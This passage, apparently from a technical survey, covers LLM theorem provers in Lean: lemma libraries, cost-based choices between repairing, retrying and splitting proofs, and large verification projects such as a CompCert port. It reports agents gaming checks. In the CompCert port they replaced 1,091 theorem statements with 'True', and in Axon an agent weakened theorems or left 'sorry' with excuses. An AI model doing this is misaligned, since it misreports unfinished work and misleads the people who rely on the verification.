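Suppose a theorem has two decompositions. The first has three subgoals, two proved and one untouched, so it scores 2/3. The second has two subgoals. One is proved, which scores 1, and the other is split into two parts, only one of them proved, which scores 1/2. The second decomposition therefore scores (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4, which is also the theorem's score.

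The score reaches 1 only when the theorem has a complete proof, and it never falls as a graph grows. But it doesn't account for how hard each subgoal is, so proving three trivial subgoals out of four gives a decomposition a score of 3/4, even if the fourth is as hard as the theorem itself.

ProofEvolve turns a proved goal into a general lemma, called a schema, by a fixed procedure. It keeps the assumptions the proof uses, drops the others, and lets the local variables stand for arbitrary values. Suppose a proof about a number n > 5 shows in one step that 3 divides n because 3 divides n². If this step never uses n > 5, the schema is that for every integer n, if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The 3 stays because it is not a variable, so this procedure generalises less than DreamProver's.

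When a later goal is to prove that 3 divides a + b, ProofEvolve can apply the schema with a + b in place of n. If Lean cannot prove from the available assumptions that 3 divides (a + b)², that statement becomes a new subgoal.

### What ProofEvolve's library adds

In the first of several tests of the library, Ye and colleagues constructed families of theorems in which later theorems depend on lemmas from earlier ones. ProofEvolve proved 19.8% of these when it kept its library and 7.3% when it started each theorem with an empty one. This shows that keeping the library helps when there are lemmas to reuse, but the test does not measure how often that is the case for ordinary theorems.

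A second test used competition-style theorems from the Lean Workbook collection. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B attempted 9,584 of them once each, and its 5,546 valid proofs became the library. For each new theorem, a search engine selected eight entries, and the model received their statements and proofs before making a single attempt.

Many theorems in Lean Workbook are near-copies of one another. Ye and colleagues removed duplicates, then used five language models to compare each of 1,000 test theorems with its closest matches in the library. They excluded the 256 theorems for which at least two models identified a near-duplicate.

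| Material in the prompt | Success rate on the other 744 |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the library | 49.5% |
| Eight random entries | 49.6% |
| Eight relevant entries | 53.4% |
| 64 relevant entries | 54.8% |

Random entries add nothing, so the gain comes from finding relevant ones. A library of only 1,000 proofs already adds 3.3 points.

In this test, the model used the entries as worked examples, much as Rango uses earlier proofs, but could not cite them as lemmas. ProofEvolve's graphs and schemas were also switched off. The result is therefore evidence for learning from similar proofs rather than for reusing stored lemmas.

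Over three runs, there were 351 cases in which the model succeeded with relevant entries after failing without them. Ye and colleagues add that 91.7% of these newly solved cases do not copy any of the proofs shown. But a gain of 3.9 points over 3 × 744 attempts is only about 87 net successes, so in roughly 264 cases the model must have succeeded without the entries and failed with them. Many of the 351 are therefore probably due to chance, and the 91.7% is weak evidence of how the library helps.

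By the same numbers, a second attempt without the library might help more. If two plain attempts differ about as much as an attempt with the entries and one without, the second would solve roughly 264 cases that the first missed, a gain of nearly 12 points. Building the library took 9,584 attempts, or about 13 for each test theorem. As with DreamProver, that effort makes sense only over a much longer series of theorems.

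In a third test, Ye and colleagues ran the full system with Claude Opus 4.8 on 60 Olympiad problems. It solved 32, but only 14 when it could not apply schemas. Schemas can come from the theorem ProofEvolve is working on as well as from earlier ones, so the test does not separate the effect of a lasting library from that of sharing within one problem, which LEAP already provides. LEAP solved about 22 of these problems with the same model, so ProofEvolve without schemas was also weaker than LEAP.

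### VeriBase: programs together with their theorems

Lemma libraries may suit software verification better than competition mathematics, because many programs perform the same operations, such as sorting lists, counting items or searching strings. *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a Lean library from solved programming tasks, each of which requires a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. It stores each theorem with the function it describes, because the theorem cannot be used without that function.

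VeriBase first has an agent solve the tasks, then generalises the solutions, starting with the code. For example, one solution sorts numbers by their last digit, using a helper function that inserts a number into a sorted list. VeriBase replaces "last digit" with an arbitrary function, so the helper works with any sorting criterion. It then adapts the theorem that the helper neither loses nor duplicates an element.

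Finally, VeriBase combines the results from different tasks. It considers only functions and theorems that have close counterparts in at least three tasks. It adds each candidate to the library, skips it if the library already has something at least as general, or merges it with an overlapping entry. From 4,191 tasks, VeriBase built a general library of 1,609 definitions and 3,239 theorems.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this library on three benchmarks with three models, allowing half an hour per task. It improved the success rate in all nine combinations and raised the average from 63.0% to 73.0%. A second library, built from other tasks in the same benchmark, raised the average to 78.5%.

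Another experiment, with the model GLM 5.2 on 100 tasks from one benchmark, compared different ways of storing the same solutions.

| Library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Original solutions, unprocessed | 72% |
| Combined across tasks, but not generalised | 71% |
| Generalised, but not combined across tasks | 65% |
| Theorems without code | 74% |
| Code without theorems | 75% |
| Full VeriBase | 85% |

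Generalising without combining produced the largest library, with more than 17,000 entries, and the worst result. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a smaller library gives cleaner search results, which matches DreamProver's results with unsorted lemmas. Each version was run only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the full library's lead is larger than that.

They also counted references to library entries in 661 successful solutions. Of these, 173 cite at least one library theorem and 117 cite library code. The true numbers are probably higher, because the count misses abbreviated names and lemmas that tactics apply automatically. The count doesn't measure how many solutions share the same theorem, but all the entries come from other tasks, so each of these solutions draws on earlier work.

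In one case, a theorem about the largest value in a list came from a task about the number of people in a waiting room. GLM 5.2 cited the theorem in a task about intervals on a line and finished in 213 seconds, whereas it had run out of time without the library.

The library also shortened the average task by 13%, but with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheapest of the three models, it raised the cost per task by between 18% and 33%, partly because the search results made the prompts longer. Building the general library cost about $431, most of it for solving the original tasks. If those tasks have already been solved, building the library costs about $62. DeepSeek needs only about seven cents per task without a library, so $431 would pay for about 6,000 further attempts.

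Some of this work could instead go into the libraries that everyone already uses. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for small facts that mathematicians take for granted but mathlib lacks. The system produced 1,506 lemmas with checked proofs, and a few of them have been accepted into mathlib. Liu, Xie and colleagues measured how many of the proposed lemmas could be proved by models, but we don't yet know how often later proofs will need them.

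## Deciding whether to repair, retry or split

Repairs, proof sketches and lemma libraries share a budget. When Lean rejects a proof, a system can repair it, write a new one or split the theorem into subgoals. It can also abandon the theorem and spend the money on another. Most systems try these options in a preset order. Hilbert, for example, always tries four complete proofs before it writes a sketch. Some systems from 2026 instead estimate what the next action will cost and how likely it is to work.

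### Chance of success per dollar

Suppose that action A costs c_A and succeeds with probability p_A, that action B costs c_B and succeeds with probability p_B, and that the system will try the second if the first fails. Starting with A costs c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B on average, and starting with B costs c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. Starting with A is cheaper exactly when

p_A / c_A > p_B / c_B.

So the system should start with the action that has the higher chance of success per unit of cost. In an invented example, the choices after a rejected proof are:

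| Action | Cost | Chance of success | Chance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the rejected script | $0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Write a new script | $0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Split the theorem and prove every subgoal | $1.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The repair comes first, although the split is far more likely to succeed.

These estimates should change as attempts fail. As in the earlier calculation for repair loops, suppose that half of all scripts follow a sound plan, and that each repair succeeds with probability 0.2 for these and never for the others. Each failed repair then makes a bad plan more likely. After n failures, the chance that the plan is sound is

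0.8^n / (0.8^n + 1),

and the next repair succeeds with 0.2 times that probability. After five failures this is 0.049, or 0.49 per dollar, so a new script is now slightly better value.

The same reasoning applies to new scripts, if there is an even chance that the model can prove the theorem in a single script at all. After eight failed repairs of the first script and four failed new scripts, costing $1.60 in total, splitting has the best ratio. A system that never updated its estimates would still be repairing the first script at that point.

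The ratio also gives a stopping rule. If a proof is worth $5 to the user, an attempt is worth buying only if its chance of success per dollar is above 0.2.

The rule is less reliable when an action helps with more than one goal. Suppose two theorems cost $5 each to prove directly, and a lemma that costs $6 to prove would make both trivial. The lemma isn't worth proving for either theorem alone, but it saves $4 across the two.

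### Fixed limits

The usual stopping rule is a fixed budget. *ProofCoder* (2026), on software verification, sets a main limit of 200,000 tokens per lemma, not counting text that the model has already processed and rereads at a discount. It also sets limits of five million tokens in total and 30 minutes. In preliminary experiments, success improved little beyond these limits.

A fixed limit can also trigger a restart. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) describes a prover that makes four attempts in parallel and stops when their combined cost reaches $12, because the model's reasoning tends to wander after that. On a predator-prey problem, the first four attempts reached the limit without finding a proof, but a second set of four found one.

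The prover in *VERITAS* (2026) sets a search limit for each theorem. It first samples several complete proofs. If they all fail, a model uses the failed proofs and Lean's error messages to estimate whether a longer search would succeed. If success seems unlikely, the prover sets a low limit.

### Learning from the way attempts fail

Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, describe a system that decides after each failure whether to try the same goal again. It works as follows:

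1. A general-purpose model, GPT-OSS-20B, breaks the problem into lemmas in ordinary language, and a second model states them in Lean.
2. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B tries to prove the theorem from these lemmas, then tries to prove each lemma that the proof used.
3. After two failed attempts at any of these goals, a small statistical model called the router estimates q, the probability that the next attempt will succeed. It takes the average cost of the earlier attempts as the expected cost c.
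4. If q − λc is positive, the prover tries again. Otherwise the system discards the whole set of lemmas and starts with a new one, up to eight times.

λ sets how much a unit of computation counts against a chance of success. With only these two choices, the test is equivalent to q/c > λ.

The router estimates q from the number of failures, the similarity of the failed proofs and the variety of their error messages. The estimated chance of success is highest when the proofs resemble one another but fail with different errors. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues suggest that similar proofs mean the prover has settled on a strategy, and that varied errors mean the mistakes are in the details. If every attempt ends in the same error, the prover is probably stuck.

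The researchers tested the system on PutnamBench problems that a larger version of Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved. They trained the router on 42 problems and tested it on 43 others. To save computation when comparing many policies, they generated 64 attempts per goal in advance and replayed them in random order. They measured the computation used rather than the dollars spent.

| Policy | Problems solved | Computation (millions of units) |
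|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of attempts, medium budget | 41.8% | 22.0 |
| Router, medium budget | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Fixed number of attempts, high budget | 44.0% | 28.1 |
| Router, high budget | 43.7% | 20.0 |

Averaged over the range of success rates, the router reduced computation by 28.2%. Over 16 divisions of the problems into training and test sets, the average reduction was 24.1%. A router that used only the number of failed attempts reduced computation by 13.4%, so nearly half of the benefit comes from that count. Stopping after five identical errors in a row did much worse than the router.

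The same method would have saved 71.9% if it had used the true success probability of each goal. When Rögnvaldsson and colleagues added random errors of about three percentage points to these probabilities, the saving fell to 27.7%, roughly what the router achieves. This is probably because many goals have success probabilities near zero, where an error of three points can make a hopeless goal look worth another attempt.

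The router never chooses between repairing and splitting. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues propose extending it to pick the action with the largest q − λc, but they have not tested this. In the invented example, with λ = 0.2 per dollar, q − λc is 0.08 for the repair and 0.15 for the split, so the system would split first. But repairing once and then splitting if the repair fails costs $1.45 on average, compared with $1.56 in the opposite order, for the same overall chance of a proof. The ratio q/c is therefore the better guide when the system can try one action after another.

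### LEVER: putting a price on open subgoals

*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that chooses between ways of splitting a theorem. Like LEAP, it stores goals and decompositions in an AND-OR graph. LEAP explores its graph depth-first, whereas LEVER works on the partial proof that seems to need the least work to finish.

LEVER uses a language model to estimate how many dollars it will take to prove each open goal, choosing from seven price ranges. The estimated cost of finishing a decomposition is the sum of the estimates for its open subgoals. A goal's estimated cost is that of its cheapest decomposition, or the likely cost of a new decomposition if that is clearly lower. LEVER then works on the open goals in the cheapest partial proof, proving them directly or splitting them further, and updates the estimates. Each failed attempt multiplies a goal's estimated cost by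 about 1.85, so an estimate of $0.20 rises to $0.37 after one failure and $0.68 after two.

A Putnam problem from 1972 shows how LEVER uses these prices. The problem asks which functions preserve the limits of running averages. LEVER priced the theorem at $0.72, but its first decomposition left three subgoals with a combined price of $1.54. LEVER switches to a new decomposition if it expects to cut the cost by a factor of at least 1.85. Here the expected factor was about 2.1 ($1.54 / $0.72), so it dropped the first decomposition. The second left two subgoals with a combined price of $0.91, and LEVER proved both. The whole run cost $1.75. Nobody tried the rejected subgoals, so we don't know whether switching saved money.

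The estimates are rough. In a test on separate problems, the model picked the right range for 34% of goals and was at most one range off for 75%. Its estimates were too low by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with an open-source agent from NearAI that does all its work in one long conversation. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a limit of $3 per problem. The 80 test problems came from the harder part of PutnamBench, excluding the 50 most expensive problems. They counted each unsolved problem as $3, which is close to the real figure because 94% of the NearAI agent's failures used the full amount. The last three rows are calculated from the published averages.

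| | NearAI agent | LEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 80.0% | 96.3% |
| Average cost per problem | $1.44 | $0.95 |
| Average cost of a solved problem | $1.05 | $0.87 |
| Total spending per solved problem | $1.80 | $0.99 |
| Share of spending on unsolved problems | 42% | 12% |

LEVER's choice of decomposition probably explains little of this gain. Jain and colleagues attribute the savings to shorter prompts, because LEVER works on each subgoal in a separate conversation. LEVER read 17.9 million tokens per problem, compared with 42.0 million for the NearAI agent. Jain and colleagues also say that cases like the 1972 problem are rare. They did not test a version of LEVER that splits theorems the same way but ignores the prices.

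### CoCo-Prover: choosing between kinds of work

CoCo-Prover, which Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, built for proofs about software in Lean, does choose between writing, splitting and changing course. At each step, it lists the open goals that are ready for work and groups similar ones. A language model acting as router sees the goals, earlier failures, Lean's errors and the money already spent. It picks a group of goals and one of four actions:

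- An automatic search with Lean's tactics, which needs no model call.
- A proof writer, which drafts a proof and repairs it for a limited number of rounds.
- A lemma planner, which proposes helper lemmas, preferably ones that several goals can use.
- A recovery reviewer, which looks for a counterexample to a goal that has resisted proof, or judges whether another route would be cheaper. If so, it goes back to the last point unaffected by the failure.

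The router also sets how much reasoning the chosen component may do. Its main instruction is to prefer the action with the lowest expected total cost when several are equally likely to get the theorems proved.

Yao and colleagues derive a condition for when a direct attempt is worth its cost. Suppose that the attempt costs κ, finishes the remaining work with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. If the best strategy would need a further J dollars on average, the attempt is worth buying when

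κ ≤ p × J.

With $2 of expected work left, a 10% chance of finishing at once is worth up to $0.20. The router relies on the language model's judgement to approximate the best choice, without calculating J.

Yao and colleagues tested CoCo-Prover on CLEVER, VERINA and AlgoVeri, three benchmarks of theorems about single functions. The strongest competitor was Humanize, a Lean prover built on general coding agents. Each system had a budget of $30 per problem. The costs below are averages over the problems both systems solved.

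| Model and benchmark | Solved by Humanize | Solved by CoCo-Prover | Cost per theorem, Humanize | Cost per theorem, CoCo-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra, CLEVER | 97.5% | 100% | $0.87 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, VERINA | 98.9% | 100% | $1.60 | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, AlgoVeri | 85.7% | 89.6% | $1.02 | $1.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CLEVER | 91.9% | 96.9% | $0.45 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, VERINA | 73.5% | 100% | $0.78 | $0.18 |
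| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AlgoVeri | 66.2% | 93.5% | $0.59 | $0.30 |

CoCo-Prover's savings range from 1.3% to 30.9% with GPT-5.6-Terra. They are larger with DeepSeek, partly because Humanize relies on software designed for other companies' models and so fits DeepSeek poorly.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of action. Across the three benchmarks, CoCo-Prover solved 419 of 427 problems with GPT-5.6-Terra, at about $1.00 per solved problem, and 417 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at about $0.40.

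To test how much CoCo-Prover's router contributes, Yao and colleagues replaced it with a fixed order of actions on 30 problems, using Gemini-3.5-Flash. The cost rose by 39.9%, and the number of solved problems fell from 30 to 29. Without the lemma planner, the cost rose by 41.6% and the system solved 27 problems. Without the automatic search, the cost was 5.8% higher, which is within the normal variation between runs.

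Deciding late to split a proof can waste money, as one CLEVER problem shows. A function writes the numbers from 0 to n with spaces between them, and the task is to prove that splitting the text at the spaces returns the same numbers. Lean's library lacks several facts about these text operations. Humanize, using GPT-5.6-Terra, spent $10.74 over nine rounds, with 84% of it going to the first eight, which all failed. In the third round it proved a useful intermediate fact but did not save it, and four of the next five rounds got stuck on the same internal function. CoCo-Prover stated a lemma about that function, proved it for less than four cents and finished the whole proof for $2.36.

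### What a larger budget buys

Success rates usually rise steeply at first and then level off as agents use more computation. AxProverBase and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, both using GPT-5.6-Terra, solved few further problems after spending about $5 per problem, although the limit was $30. In the experiments by Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, raising the fixed policy's computation by 28%, from 22.0 to 28.1 million units, increased the share of solved problems by only 2.2 percentage points.

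A different method can raise the level at which the curve flattens. In the same experiments, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 23 of 85 problems by writing up to 256 whole proofs for each. With sets of lemmas and a high budget, it solved 45. At equal amounts of computation, the lemmas raised the success rate by an average of 91.7%.

The reported cost of a proof depends on how researchers count failures. Yao and colleagues compare costs only on problems that both systems solved, because an agent that gives up early or cheats on a hard theorem would otherwise look cheap. But this leaves out the money spent on theorems the system never proves, which a user also has to pay. *h1* (2026) notes the same omission in the published costs of another prover, AlphaProof Nexus, and also reports average spending over all groups of attempts, including those that found no proof.

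### Why failure is hard to recognise

A failed search does not show that a statement is false. The statement may be true, but its proof may be too long for the budget or depend on an idea the model rarely generates. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) assigns each statement the length of its shortest proof that fits the budget, or infinity if none fits. False statements and true ones whose shortest proof is slightly too long therefore both get infinity.

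Searches that will fail can also be hard to recognize. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) examines 451 failed runs of an Isabelle prover. Most got deep into a proof before running out of budget on goals that Sledgehammer could not prove either. An automatic test found a counterexample to at least one search goal for only 23 of a separate set of 241 theorems that the prover failed to prove. Such a counterexample refutes only that goal, not the theorem.

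CoCo-Prover tests its helper lemmas in a similar way, first with random values and then with awkward cases generated by a model. In a project about intervals of numbers, one of the planner's lemmas stated that inserting an interval into a list always gives a list of nonempty intervals, which is false if the list already contains an empty one. Testing exposed the mistake, and the planner added the missing assumption. But tests are often inconclusive, as they were for three of the nine helper lemmas in the proof about numbers and spaces. All three lemmas turned out to be true.

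An agent that gives up early can also miss proofs it would have found by continuing. In an earlier run without the $3 limit, the NearAI agent solved all 672 PutnamBench problems. Most of the easier ones took less than an hour, but 20 of the 50 most expensive needed more than one attempt, and one took five and a half days.

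## Whole software projects and research mathematics

In most of the experiments so far, the system was given the definitions and the theorem and only had to find a proof. A whole project also requires deciding how to represent a computer's memory or a floating-point number, what each lemma should state, and what to do first. Hundreds of lemmas may depend on one definition. If that definition is wrong, some of them become unprovable and others will need new proofs. When many agents work in parallel, dozens can build on the same mistake before anyone notices.

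Projects also differ in whether the agents formalise a known proof or look for a new one.

### CompCert4Lean: an existing proof in a new language

The largest project of the first kind is a port of CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Coq to Lean. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how one person directing parallel coding agents completed it in about six weeks, between 11 August and 24 September 2026. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol at first and GPT-6 Astra in the last week.

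CompCert translates a C program into assembly code through a series of passes, each with its own correctness proof. Together, the proofs show that the assembly code does only what the C program allows, as long as the C program has no undefined behaviour. The agents had every definition, theorem and proof from the Coq version, so they did not have to discover why the compiler is correct.

The work was still far from mechanical, because Lean has different tactics, libraries and automation. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, ITPEval, in which GPT-5.5 completed only 36 of 696 proof translations between proof assistants on the first attempt. Porting Iris, a Coq framework for reasoning about programs, took a large group several years.

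The port went through six stages:

1. Agents looked for design choices that could cause trouble later and tested them in small experiments.
2. They divided the project into 166 units along its dependencies. Working in parallel, they translated the definitions and theorem statements but left most proofs open.
3. Other agents compared the translations with the Coq source and repaired the errors.
4. Once the definitions and statements were fixed, agents worked on the proofs in parallel.
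5. The person started separate sessions for the proofs that remained.
6. Agents assembled a working compiler and made it faster.

One early experiment concerned programs that run forever, producing an endless series of outputs. Coq can store such a series as infinite data, but the version of Lean used here could not, so the agents represented it as a function that returns the nth output for any n. This changed what it means for two series to be equal, and the agents therefore also checked the theorems that rely on equality. Floating-point numbers took much longer, about 108 hours of agent time. Lean's own model treats all "not a number" values as the same, whereas a C program can tell them apart by their bits.

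To keep parallel agents from interfering with one another, every definition had a single owner, and each agent worked on its own copy of the project and could change only its assigned files.

### The errors that reviewers found

The first review found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had replaced with `True`. Lean accepts a proof of `True` immediately, but such a proof establishes nothing about the compiler. The project had also appeared to compile even though most of it had never run, because the main file imported none of the translated modules.

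Another error was harder to spot. The Coq source says that a list contains an element x, up to some notion of equivalence, if x matches the first element or the rest of the list contains x. An agent had instead written that some element of the list matches x. The two definitions are logically equivalent, but later proofs used induction on the original two cases, which the new version lacked. The agents restored the original form.

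Reviewers went through the definitions eleven times. The number of units with a critical finding peaked at 104 and had fallen to one by the last round. Reviewers found the last error whose repair affected much of the project in the third round, so Wang and colleagues think they could have stopped earlier, though they could not have known this at the time. The review was also incomplete, because 25 units had no accepted result in the last check of the list of theorems to prove. The person decided to go ahead anyway.

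### Proving 4,908 statements

The final list contained 4,908 proof obligations, of which 170 were already complete. Each agent received up to four related obligations from the same file. If it proved only two, the project kept those two, and other agents tried the rest one at a time. A new proof had to leave the statement and all existing definitions unchanged.

This automatic stage completed 4,267 of the 4,738 open obligations, or 90.1%, before the person stopped it with work still in the queue. Many of the 471 remaining obligations were basic facts that other proofs relied on, including 161 about integers. The person then opened sessions on individual files, allowed longer time limits and started a new conversation when one grew too long, and the agents found all the remaining proofs.

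Two errors in the definitions and statements were found only at this stage. In one, converting 1.0 from single to double precision and then to an integer gave 0, which made four of the theorems false. In the other, a theorem was missing two of its assumptions. In both cases, agents reopened the statements only after proving in Lean that they were false. A stalled search did not count as a reason to change a statement.

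### What the person did and what the port cost

The person sent 1,071 substantive messages. Of these, 951 organised the work, for example by assigning proofs or scheduling reviews, and 117 asked technical questions or approved proposals. Only three proposed something technical. In one, the person mistakenly suggested replacing the `True` statements with `sorry`, and an agent replied that it had to restore the exact statements. In another, the person overruled an agent's plan to patch a prototype and had the agents build a component modelled on CompCert's own. AI agents sorted the messages into these categories, and the person settled the unclear cases. All messages count equally, whether they are a brief "continue" or a decision that changes the design.

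| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and experiments | 11–17 August | 9.1 | 11% |
| Translating definitions and statements | 17–20 August | 2.2 | 3% |
| Review and repair | 20 August–2 September | 49.0 | 59% |
| Automatic proving | 2–21 September | 22.1 | 27% |
| Guided proving | 21–22 September | 0.7 | 1% |
| Assembling the compiler | 22–24 September | 0.4 | 0.5% |

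Review used more than twice as many tokens as both proving stages together. The total was 83.5 billion tokens, of which the models wrote only 0.29 billion. Most of the rest was text that they reread at a discounted price. The true total is higher, because about 3,000 sessions have no token counts.

The result has 391,963 lines of Lean, compared with 149,038 lines in the corresponding Coq files. The Lean version takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program. On 18,807 test programs, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code at each of the nine stages that Wang and colleagues compared.

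### New optimisations with new proofs

After the port, Wang and colleagues asked agents to make the compiled programs run faster while keeping the correctness theorem. GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours on the Lean version and, separately, 24 hours on the Coq original. In Lean it added three optimisations that CompCert did not have, so it had to find proofs as well as write them down.

One of these optimisations swaps neighbouring instructions that do not depend on each other. After the first instruction of the pair, the old and new programs have executed different instructions, so their states differ. Astra's proof tracks this difference until both instructions have run and the states agree again.

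On 29 test programs, Astra's Lean compiler produced code that ran 11.7% faster than the original's, compared with 2.3% for its Coq compiler. Astra completed 106 full builds of the compiler and proofs in Lean and 40 in Coq. These results are weak evidence that agents work better in Lean, since Astra made only one run in each language and the Lean version was slightly faster at the start. But the final Lean compiler took about twice as long to compile programs as the original, while the Coq one took only 5% longer. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 improved existing optimisations but added no new verified ones in either language.

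### Axon: a verified compiler from scratch

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler built in 34 days with Claude Code, which wrote the programming language, the compiler and all the proofs. Axon had no earlier version to copy. Its language resembles early Fortran and is much simpler than C, and programmers cannot define their own procedures. The proofs were new but used existing methods, and Rinard considers it almost certain that the model's training data included earlier verified compilers.

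Searching for Lean proofs took the overwhelming majority of the agent's working time. Automatic proving was also the longest stage of the CompCert port, at 20 calendar days against 14 for review, although review used most of the tokens. Unlike the port, Axon had no original to compare its definitions with, and Rinard only skimmed the parts that the proofs do not cover.

The design kept changing as Axon grew. Adding a feature such as floating-point numbers meant updating the languages, the compiler and the proofs. The proofs lagged behind the code, so the compiler was unverified for most of the project.

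When a proof became difficult, the agent often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions or left a `sorry` with an explanation of why this was acceptable. It also spent long periods on theorems that were false or much harder than necessary. The solution was often to change something other than the proof. In one case, the agent was struggling to prove facts about the compiler's temporary variables, and recording each variable's type explicitly provided the missing information.

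Rinard also reduced the amount that needed proof by checking the output of Axon's optimisations instead of proving the optimisations correct. Each optimisation outputs a new version of the program and a certificate listing facts that relate the new version to the old. A checker of about 1,000 lines examines the certificate, and more than 4,500 lines of proof establish that the two versions are equivalent in the required sense whenever the checker accepts. If the checker rejects the certificate, the compiler discards that optimisation.

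An early optimisation, for example, assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout the loop. This is wrong if the loop sets the variable twice. The checker rejected those cases, and the optimisation remained safe to use in the others. Within minutes, the agent also wrote a better rule for choosing which values to keep in registers. The new rule made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast and required no changes to the proofs.

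### Goedel-Code-Prover: scoring a split before using it

Most research on verified software still concerns single functions. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to prove that a given Lean function meets its specification. The model first splits the theorem into lemmas, always choosing the most complex open goal to split next, and then proves each lemma with the help of Lean's error messages.

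The system scores every proposed split. It counts the logical and program operators in the goal G and in each lemma, which gives the numbers d(G) and d₁, …, dₖ. It then computes

D = T · log(exp(d₁/T) + … + exp(dₖ/T)),

score = 1 − D / d(G).

D is close to the count for the largest lemma, and T controls how much the other lemmas add to D. The score is 0 if this formula gives a negative number, if Lean cannot derive the goal from the lemmas, or if random tests find a counterexample to any lemma.

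Li and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the only number that occurs once in a list where every other number occurs twice. The theorem has 18 operators, and a good split produces two lemmas, one with 7 operators and one with 8. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54. Counting operators is a crude measure of difficulty, since a short statement can be very hard to prove. Even so, on the benchmark Verina, a proved theorem had a better score than an unproved one in about 90% of pairs.

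Many splits fail these checks. Depending on the benchmark, Lean rejected 45% to 59% of attempts because the lemmas did not yield the goal. Random tests refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of runs.

| Splits the theorem | Proves the lemmas | Verina tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| No split | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
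| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

Across Verina and two other benchmarks, Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 theorems. The best of the other models tested, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 23.8%. But the comparison did not give the systems equal computation. Most of the other models wrote up to 128 independent proofs per theorem, while Goedel-Code-Prover could revise each lemma up to 128 times. On Verina, it proved 68.8% of the theorems with 32 complete runs per theorem, but only 29.1% with a single run.

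Random tests refuted another 47 of the 427 theorems, so at most 380 can be proved. CoCo-Prover, with a stronger model, solved 419 of 427 problems from the same three benchmarks, so it must have used different versions or counted disproofs as solutions.

### Simple loops against structured search

Two MIT master's theses from May 2026 compare elaborate search methods with a simple repair loop. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, used 423 Lean specifications that each require a model to write both the program and the proof. In the simple loop, one agent can search mathlib, submit code and read Lean's errors in a single conversation. In the tree searches, a parent model gives different strategies to several subagents and decides which attempts to continue. Each system could make up to 50 model calls per task.

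| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One agent in one conversation | 95.0% |
| Tree search that passes on partial proofs | 67.8% |
| Tree search that can resume conversations, but starts new subagents from scratch | 81.8% |
| The same, but new subagents can inherit an earlier conversation | 88.2% |

New subagents received the partial proof but not the conversation behind it, so they wasted many calls repeating earlier library searches. They made about 11 searches for every submission, compared with five for the single agent. LEVER had saved money by giving each subgoal a separate conversation, but on these tasks it was worth keeping what the agent had already learned.

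Tree search led at first on the hardest tasks, which involve arithmetic on very large numbers. After 20 calls it had solved 35.5% of them, and the single agent had solved 32.3%. By 50 calls the single agent had solved 87.1% and tree search 72.6%. Yao suggests that trying several strategies helps to find one that works, but switching between them interrupts the long series of corrections that some proofs need.

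*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) tested a system that splits theorems recursively, much as Hilbert does. On 26 tasks that an initial baseline had failed, a loop with five repairs solved 12. The full system, with a second model that reviews failed proofs, solved 18 but reportedly cost about seven times as much ($132.69 against $18.85). A version without the reviewer solved 17 for $43.51.

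On Verina, Tan's simple loop with GPT-5.3 Codex solved 117 of 187 tasks, or 62.6%. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the same model solved fewer than 20% with 128 independent proof attempts per task. The tasks were not identical, because Tan's system also wrote the programs and could choose ones that were easier to verify. Still, much of Goedel-Code-Prover's lead over general-purpose models probably comes from testing those models without feedback.

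High scores on single functions do not carry over to real projects. Tan also built Dalek-Bench from the Lean verification of curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library written in Rust. Each task contains a main theorem and several helper lemmas, with the original proofs of those lemmas removed. On a sample of 30 tasks, the simple loop solved three, the loop with Lean tools solved five, and the recursive system had solved two in a run that was still unfinished when Tan reported it. All three scores are low, and the numbers are too small to rank the methods. To write these proofs, a model has to learn the project's conventions, which lemmas the project already has and how its proofs fit together. The recursive system often used up its budget on unproductive subgoals.

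### New theorems and their formal versions

Formalising a proof in research mathematics can be a large project even when the proof is already known. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, mathematicians used Lean to formalise a recent theorem by Peter Scholze. Tan notes that a team of experts needed a month just to state its key intermediate theorem.

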